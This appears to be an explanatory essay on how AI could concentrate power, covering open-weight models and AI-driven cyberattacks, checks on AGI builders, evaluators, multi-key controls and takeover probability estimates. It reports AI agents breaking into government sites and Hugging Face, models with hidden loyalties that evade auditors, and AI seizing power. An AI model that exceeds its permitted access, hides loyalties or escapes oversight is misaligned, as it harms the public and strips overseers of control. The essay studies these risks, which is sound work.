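Covenant-72B's results show how far such models are from the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. That was impressive for a group of strangers using about 60% as much compute, but it put the project more than two and a half years behind Meta. The best Chinese open-weight models are only about half a year behind the frontier. For now, wide access to strong AI depends much less on blockchains than on companies that choose to publish their models, and they can stop publishing new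 ones at any time.

### What wide access costs

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back from criminals. A company can ban a customer who uses its AI to plan attacks, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see who is using it, and users can remove its safeguards with further training.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It blamed tools that let AI agents search for weaknesses and break into systems by themselves. Security teams had originally built such tools to test their own defences. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to other models from illegal resellers. One tool, Artex, was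 reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and states were using it.

This is good evidence that wide access has downsides. It doesn't show how much of the rise came from open models, because the NCSC didn't separate them from resold access to closed ones. A ban on publishing weights wouldn't stop the resellers, and attackers could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

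The NCSC found that the agents exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, though they worked faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. They generated so much activity that they were easy to detect, but future versions may be stealthier. Ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks, which should reassure a well-run bank more than a small clinic with old software and no security staff.

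Defenders can use AI as well. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that it was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month. Open models are particularly useful to defenders outside the leading companies' restricted programmes.

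However, attackers and defenders don't benefit equally. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can try another, but a hospital harms itself if its defensive agent shuts down the wrong server. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* accepts that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, although they can still do a lot. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

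The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on the kind of attack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus that quickly. If an open model helped someone make a dangerous virus, defenders would therefore find it much harder to respond, even with the same model. This makes the case for publishing weights stronger for a model that is good at hacking than for one that is equally good at designing pathogens.

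Delayed release is a compromise between secrecy and immediate release. Developers could give a new model to defenders first and publish it once the defenders had fixed the flaws it found. Forethought suggests a similar approach among developers, requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware. At the growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it grows tenfold in seven to eleven months, so rivals would be about as far behind as the best open-weight models are today.

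If progress became ten times as fast, the same rule would keep rivals only three to five weeks behind. A rule that let the leader wait a fixed six months would give it a lead equal to five years of progress at the earlier pace. Measuring the delay by capability rather than time would protect competition better, but if the rule also covered public releases, defenders would have only weeks to prepare.

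## Could checks on the holders of AGI work?

Publishing the best models would give criminals access to them too. A compromise would be to let only a few organisations build AGI but have many others supervise them. Few companies run nuclear power stations, for example, but inspectors and courts can shut the reactors down. AGI's supervisors would have to know what the builders were doing and be able to stop them, even if the supervisors had no AGI of their own.

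### Training AI to refuse its owner

One check is to train AI to refuse illegal orders, so that a robot soldier would not storm a parliament no matter who told it to. This binds everyone who uses the AI, including a president, but not someone who can retrain it. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that developers' technical staff often retrain models for research, and that any retraining might produce a copy that ignores the law.

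Davidson and colleagues also want AI to refuse to help secretly make a model loyal to a chief executive, because doing so may not be illegal. But an honest researcher might build such a model to test whether auditors can detect it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the AI could allow this work and have reviewers later check the records against the researcher's official duties, or could wait until several people had approved it.

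They also raise a stricter rule, under which armed robots would never fire on people in their own country except foreign invaders. Human soldiers would have to deal with any rebellion. A robot following this rule wouldn't need to decide who the rightful president was, but a government could still try to pass off protesters as foreign agents.

AI companies have already written some rules of this kind. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ruled out mass surveillance and the erosion of civic participation. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under this version, models are to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that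 OpenAI sets.

Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, is more explicit. It says Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections and courts can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly.

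However, the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-use models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. Someone planning a coup would probably want a specialised model. Both companies can also rewrite their documents and retrain their models. The rules therefore protect the public from customers and junior employees much better than from the companies' leaders.

### Who inspects the builders?

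Auditors could check whether a model has a hidden loyalty, though the experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that they need full access to do it well. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving them access to the model's inner workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and a history of every change to it. Separate teams should control different stages of development, so that no executive could alter a model alone. Digital fingerprints of the finished model, stored in several places, would expose later tampering but not a loyalty already in the model.

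Outside evaluators have begun working inside the leading companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

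Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers knew they were seeing only part of the evidence. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in mid-November. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

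Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, one such evaluator, is not a meaningful check. Bank supervisors work for the government, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR doesn't take cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

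These ties haven't stopped METR from criticising the company. In its original review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR updated the review after Anthropic planned changes to the report. But criticising a risk assessment is much easier than accusing a chief executive of planning to seize power, especially if the company can remove evidence from the accusation. I think the company's power to revoke access is a more serious problem than the social ties, because even a completely impartial evaluator can't inspect a company that has locked it out.

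Outsiders have found problems that AI companies missed. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. OpenAI learned in August that another of its agents had broken into Australia's public health portal, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September.

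Employees may know about a danger before any auditor does. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during testing, months before the company's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Nobody was required to act on the warning, and the managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, with a representative speaking for the employee to keep them anonymous. US law could also protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of requiring evidence of a "substantial and specific danger". The paper's model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first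 year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

CRITIC sends warnings to the president, who might be the one seizing power. A warning system for AGI would therefore also need to reach judges and legislators from several parties. If AI replaces most employees, there will be fewer people to give the warning. Davidson and colleagues suggest having the AI itself alert independent people when somebody asks it to help with a coup, but this fails if the plotters can retrain the AI.

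### Requiring more than one person's approval

A military could require several officials to approve any major order to its robots. Suppose there are five officials, each with a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 95% chance of approving a lawful one. If they decide independently, the results depend on how many approvals an order needs:

| Approvals needed | Illegal order goes through | Lawful order goes through |
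|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | almost always |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 77% |

Requiring four of five officials to approve an order would block nearly all illegal orders and hardly any lawful ones. But that estimate fails if the president appoints all five for their loyalty. The protection a rule gives also depends on whom it binds. Launching an American nuclear missile takes more than one officer, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order the launch.

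Approval also takes time, which an army under attack may not have. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests instead keeping the existing chain of command and having many junior officers each control a small group of robots. A general would then have to persuade those officers, as generals do now. The robots could also have simple remote off-switches that work regardless of what their AI has learned, though whoever held all the switches could disable the army.

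Buying military AI from several suppliers would protect against one that gave its robots a hidden loyalty only if the other suppliers' robots would actively resist them. If each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of building in a hidden loyalty, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all three do is about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one does is 14%. Davidson estimates that a third of the robots would be more than enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers to design their robots, or one developer could corrupt them all.

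Sharing the best models with legislatures and courts would limit what a president or chief executive could do with exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the models' political and strategic abilities widely, but giving cyber abilities first to the people defending critical systems. They would not widely share the ability to design weapons, and would have several government bodies oversee it.

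Access to a model is much less useful without the compute to run it. A parliamentary committee running 100 copies could hardly check the work of a president running a million, so it would need a guaranteed share of the hardware. It would also need another developer's model to check that its own copies weren't secretly loyal to the president. The case for having many overseers is therefore much stronger if a few developers build AGI than if only one does.

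### Promises, and plans for laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire outside auditors to check them, and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

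*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the accord as a route to self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Voluntary steps can begin immediately, and the accord allows them to become law later. Görgen objects that there are no penalties and that no public authority receives the audits. The choice of who reads the reports is the accord's worst flaw as a check on concentrated power. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace any directors who acted on a report about him.

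OpenAI went further on 30 November, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. But models can become much more capable with little change in this measure, as successive versions of Claude Sonnet did, so a company could gain a lot of power without appearing to approach the limit.

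In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, whom companies could no longer send away. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If AI could otherwise produce a new generation every 30 days, each cycle would then take 90 to 120 days. This would slow an intelligence explosion to a third or a quarter of its speed and give courts and legislatures more time to respond.

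David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The worry is reasonable for compulsory audits, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a start-up can. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would reduce the problem, but new competitors would face the rules once they got close to the leaders.

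In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, even though Parliament could directly regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

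Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if the US government runs the only AGI project, Congress should create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what models are allowed to do. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would prepare for an attempted power grab from within. These checks would bind the project's managers, but whether they would bind the president depends largely on whether he could dismiss the board. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although Congress had protected them from being fired without cause.

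### What if the leader removes the checks?

In January 2025 Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside government agencies. That September a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. A leader with AGI could likewise dismiss the AGI's overseers, and might have finished using it before any court ruled.

*AI-Enabled Coups* accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards but expects the rest to reduce the danger substantially. Even the removable safeguards could still help, because many potential usurpers may be opportunists. If 20% of leaders would seize power when it was easy, but only 2% would do so if they first had to dismantle the safeguards in full view, the safeguards would prevent nine out of ten attempts. Powerful people also have a reason to support safeguards while nobody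 knows who will be in a position to seize power, since most of them would lose out if someone did.

Some checks can't be removed without another party's consent. The Pentagon couldn't rewrite its contract with Anthropic by itself, though it could punish the company and find another supplier. A technical lock might be harder to get around. A developer could encrypt a model and divide the key among, say, a company, a court, two political parties and an allied government, so that it takes any three of the five to unlock it.

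Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. The key is a number, s, hidden in the equation of a curve:

f(x) = s + ax + bx².

Each holder gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, its value at x = 0. Two holders cannot work out anything about s from their points, because for every possible s a curve passes through both. The organisation that manages the internet's domain name system protects a backup of its most important key in a similar way. Seven people hold parts of it, and any five of them can recover the key.

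Nobody has shown that encryption can keep a frontier model from the government or company that owns the computers. A computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and the owner could then try to copy it. Secure chips are supposed to prevent this, but in October 2025 academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a government that had seized a data centre would have. The government could also arrest the people holding the keys, if enough of them were in the country, or train a new model without the encryption.

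### Does watching the companies strengthen the state?

A government that could block a company's training runs could also threaten to do so unless the company helped it spy on opponents. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes such a threat plausible.

Separating the power to stop AI from the power to use it would help. A regulator that can only veto training runs can't order a model to attack anyone, although it can still use the veto as a threat. A company would be harder to threaten if it could appeal to a court and its evidence also went to opposition legislators. Davidson and colleagues want both the executive and the legislature to build technical expertise, and want contracts to let companies and governments each veto particularly dangerous projects. They would also involve allied countries where possible.

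Each additional overseer might leak the model or its secrets, so a government will want to keep the group small. American presidents can already limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight members of Congress, including the leaders of both parties. In 2003, after a similarly restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't properly evaluate it without consulting his staff or outside experts, which the secrecy rules prevented. The programme continued, and the public didn't learn of it until the New York Times reported it more than two years later.

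## How likely are these outcomes?

There has never been an AGI dictatorship, so nobody can calculate the chance of one from past cases. The available figures are people's judgements. The most relevant ones from 2026 come from a survey of AI risk specialists and from one writer's estimates for a list of possible takeovers.

### What 272 experts judged

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

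The experts rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 on average, just below the three highest risks, which each scored 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and 11% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The estimate for racing between developers or states fell further with such efforts, from 17% to 7%. One expert thought power centralisation would be harder to reduce because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

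All the experts, including those who hadn't rated power centralisation, also chose the three risks that worried them most. Of these experts, 23.5% chose power centralisation, which ranked second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had chosen at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

The 18% covers much more than the chance of an AI dictatorship by 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of one year's world output. An AI monopoly that overcharged its customers by $30 billion a year for four years would pass the threshold, even if no elections were cancelled. This top level of harm also included "authoritarian lock-in", which most people would consider far worse than losing $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues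 acknowledge that the harms they grouped at each level may not be equally bad.

The definition of power centralisation also combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could have given a high figure because they expected a coup or because they expected shareholders to get most of the profits. Inequality and unemployment had a separate category, so the experts probably counted some of the same harm twice.

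The study's 95% interval for the 18% average is 12.1% to 24.8%. This estimates how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. If five experts answered 2%, 4%, 4%, 10% and 70%, their average would be 18%, even though four of them answered 10% or less. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and that power centralisation was one of the risks they disagreed about most.

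Experts of a different kind might also give a much lower average. Only people who claimed relevant expertise rated each risk, and those who study power concentration probably worry about it more than most. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that isn't very reassuring, since a tenth of 18% is 1.8%.

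The drop from 18% to 11% doesn't show what any particular law would achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the safeguards in a single sentence, so each expert could imagine different ones.

The study doesn't estimate the chance of a preventive war. The closest figure for the risk that a military with AGI would cause a war is a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. But that category includes a lone criminal making a virus as well as an army using autonomous weapons, and it doesn't depend on anyone having a monopoly. The experts considered racing about as severe a risk as concentrated power, so their answers don't settle whether competing projects should merge.

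### Fewer than 25 people

On 26 November 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nonplus estimated in *Paths to extreme power concentration* that there is about a 23% chance of a much more extreme outcome, in which fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment.

In most of these futures, a head of government is among the people who take control. The two likeliest routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and that a democratic leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A partnership with the head of government removes much of that obstacle, which may be why it ranks so high.

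These numbers have wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model can keep the estimates consistent with one another and show which assumptions matter most, but it can't make the assumptions more accurate.

The 23% also applies only if both conditions hold. If there is a 50% chance that they do, futures of this kind contribute 0.5 × 23% = 11.5% to the overall probability. People with different views about AI would get different results:

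| View | Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance of solving alignment if it arrives | Chance of both | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts superintelligence | 30% | 90% | 27% | 6% |
| Expects superintelligence, doubts alignment | 95% | 30% | 29% | 7% |
| Expects both | 90% | 80% | 72% | 17% |

A low estimate of the probability of human dictatorship is not always good news. Someone who doubts that AI will be aligned gives a low estimate because they fear that AI will take power from everyone, including would-be dictators. Their estimate is nearly the same as that of someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive and expects life to go on much as before.

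This calculation is rough. Futures that don't meet the conditions add some risk too, since AGI well short of superintelligence might be enough to seize a country. People who disagree about the conditions would probably also disagree about the 23%. For example, someone who expects superintelligence to arrive slowly might choose a lower figure, because governments would have more time to react.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is worried about both conditions. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance that within a year there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it, though AI might find a solution during the intelligence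 explosion. His estimate covers only whether such a system could exist. Somebody would still have to use it to seize power, or lose control of it.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives the team's guesses, from 2% to 20%, for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. The chance is higher if several people could seize power together. The 8% from nonplus lies within this range, but the team's guesses, unlike the 8%, include futures in which superintelligence never arrives.

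The project's story also assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want but can't reliably check what goals it has, so nobody detects the coup. Better auditing would make that combination less likely, but the 2025 experiment that tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim used only a fairly weak model.

At the high end, the LessWrong post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a more than 50% chance that current trends lead by default to a stable autocracy. It relies on a simulation in which the opportunity to prevent this ends around 2027, and its author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways. A simulation can produce a precise date even if nobody knows how quickly AI will replace workers or how voters will respond.

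### Why the figures can't be averaged

The average of 18% and 23% is 20.5%, but this isn't the probability of anything.

| | Saeri and colleagues | nonplus |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Catastrophic harm from concentrated power or unequal benefits | Fewer than 25 people control the future |
| Period | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No fixed end date |
| Assumption | No new safeguards against AI risks | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment |
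| Method | Average of many experts' judgements | One writer's judgements and a simple model |

Saeri and colleagues' 18% and nonplus's 23% cover different outcomes. If a monopoly cost its customers $150 billion in 2029, Saeri and colleagues would count that as a catastrophe, but nonplus wouldn't count it as a takeover. Only nonplus would count a world dictator who came to power in 2070. Both estimates could be right even if the chance of fewer than 25 people taking over by 2030 were only 1%. In that case, most of the 18% would come from lesser harms and most of the 23% from later decades.

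Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers enormously. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. The same researchers put the date at 2116 when asked about all human occupations instead. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it's hard to see how both answers could be right. Estimates of something as vague as controlling the future are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

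A rough estimate of the risk can still be useful for some decisions. If outside audits cut the risk of a takeover by a tenth, they would lower a 2% risk by 0.2 percentage points and a 20% risk by 2 points. Audits cost little compared with the damage a permanent dictatorship would do, so they could be worth having in either case. The exact size of the risk matters much more for expensive or dangerous measures, such as putting every AI developer under one government agency.

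### The case that power stays distributed by default

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against a sudden takeover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Developers may improve models quickly, but hospitals, banks and armies still have to test them, change their own rules and retrain staff. These delays would give competitors time to catch up and legislatures time to respond.

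Like 80,000 Hours, they distinguish capability from power, which they think depends on what people allow an AI system to do.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality and concentration of power among the harms to expect from AI even if it is a normal technology. They also warn that limiting AI to a few organisations, out of fear of superintelligence, would concentrate power. Their argument therefore makes a rapid takeover seem unlikely but is much weaker against a gradual one.

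AI's rapid progress since 2025 doesn't refute sceptics who mainly argue that adoption is slow. Joel Prakken found no fall in labour's share of income since ChatGPT appeared that AI could explain, which gives their argument some support. But some organisations adopt AI much faster than the economy as a whole. In February 2026 the US military used AI to help select a thousand targets in a day, and by May Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Slow adoption across the economy is therefore a better reason to doubt that a company will outgrow the rest of the world than to doubt that a president could use AI against opponents.

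Historical evidence also supports the sceptics. 80,000 Hours, despite its concern about power concentration, accepts that mature democracies almost never have coups and that democracies rarely become full dictatorships. Suppose 30 established democracies go 50 years without a coup, or 1,500 country-years. If each had a 0.2% risk per year, the chance of no coups would be 0.998^1,500, or about 5%. The annual risk is therefore probably below 0.2%, which would put the risk for any one country over five years below 1%.

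But this calculation assumes that a coup will still need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The historical record deserves a lot of weight if governments will need people for decades, but much less if robot armies are five years away.

AI could also help spread power. 80,000 Hours suggests that it might make governments more transparent and make direct democracy easier by combining millions of people's preferences. If running models for longer became a better way to improve them than expensive training, more companies might be able to compete at the frontier. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) adds that citizens could use cheap AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which takes time and expertise today. But exposing a president's lies achieves little if nobody can remove the president, and *AI and democracy* also describes a bad scenario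 that somewhat resembles *1984*.

Autocracies may have more trouble using AI than the largest route in nonplus's estimates implies. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI's reputation for making repression cheaper and more precise hides inherent weaknesses. One difficulty is that a dictator who replaces officials with AI still needs engineers, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026). Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier compare these engineers to the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors but could also abandon them. The ruler can't judge the engineers' technical work, so they could delay a warning or change which threats the system reports without anyone in the palace noticing.

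Officials can resist AI too. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from abroad. In June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut them off for every customer until the order ended on 30 June. An autocrat whose police relied on such a model could lose access to it overnight. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that most of today's dictators could use AI to dominate the world, but it applies less to China, where private companies build strong models.

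The argument about engineers also depends on AI continuing to need people to maintain it, and Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced that it soon won't. Even if AI does still need engineers, they might share the ruler's power without returning any to the public. A dictator who depended on 20 engineers would still fit nonplus's definition of extreme power concentration.
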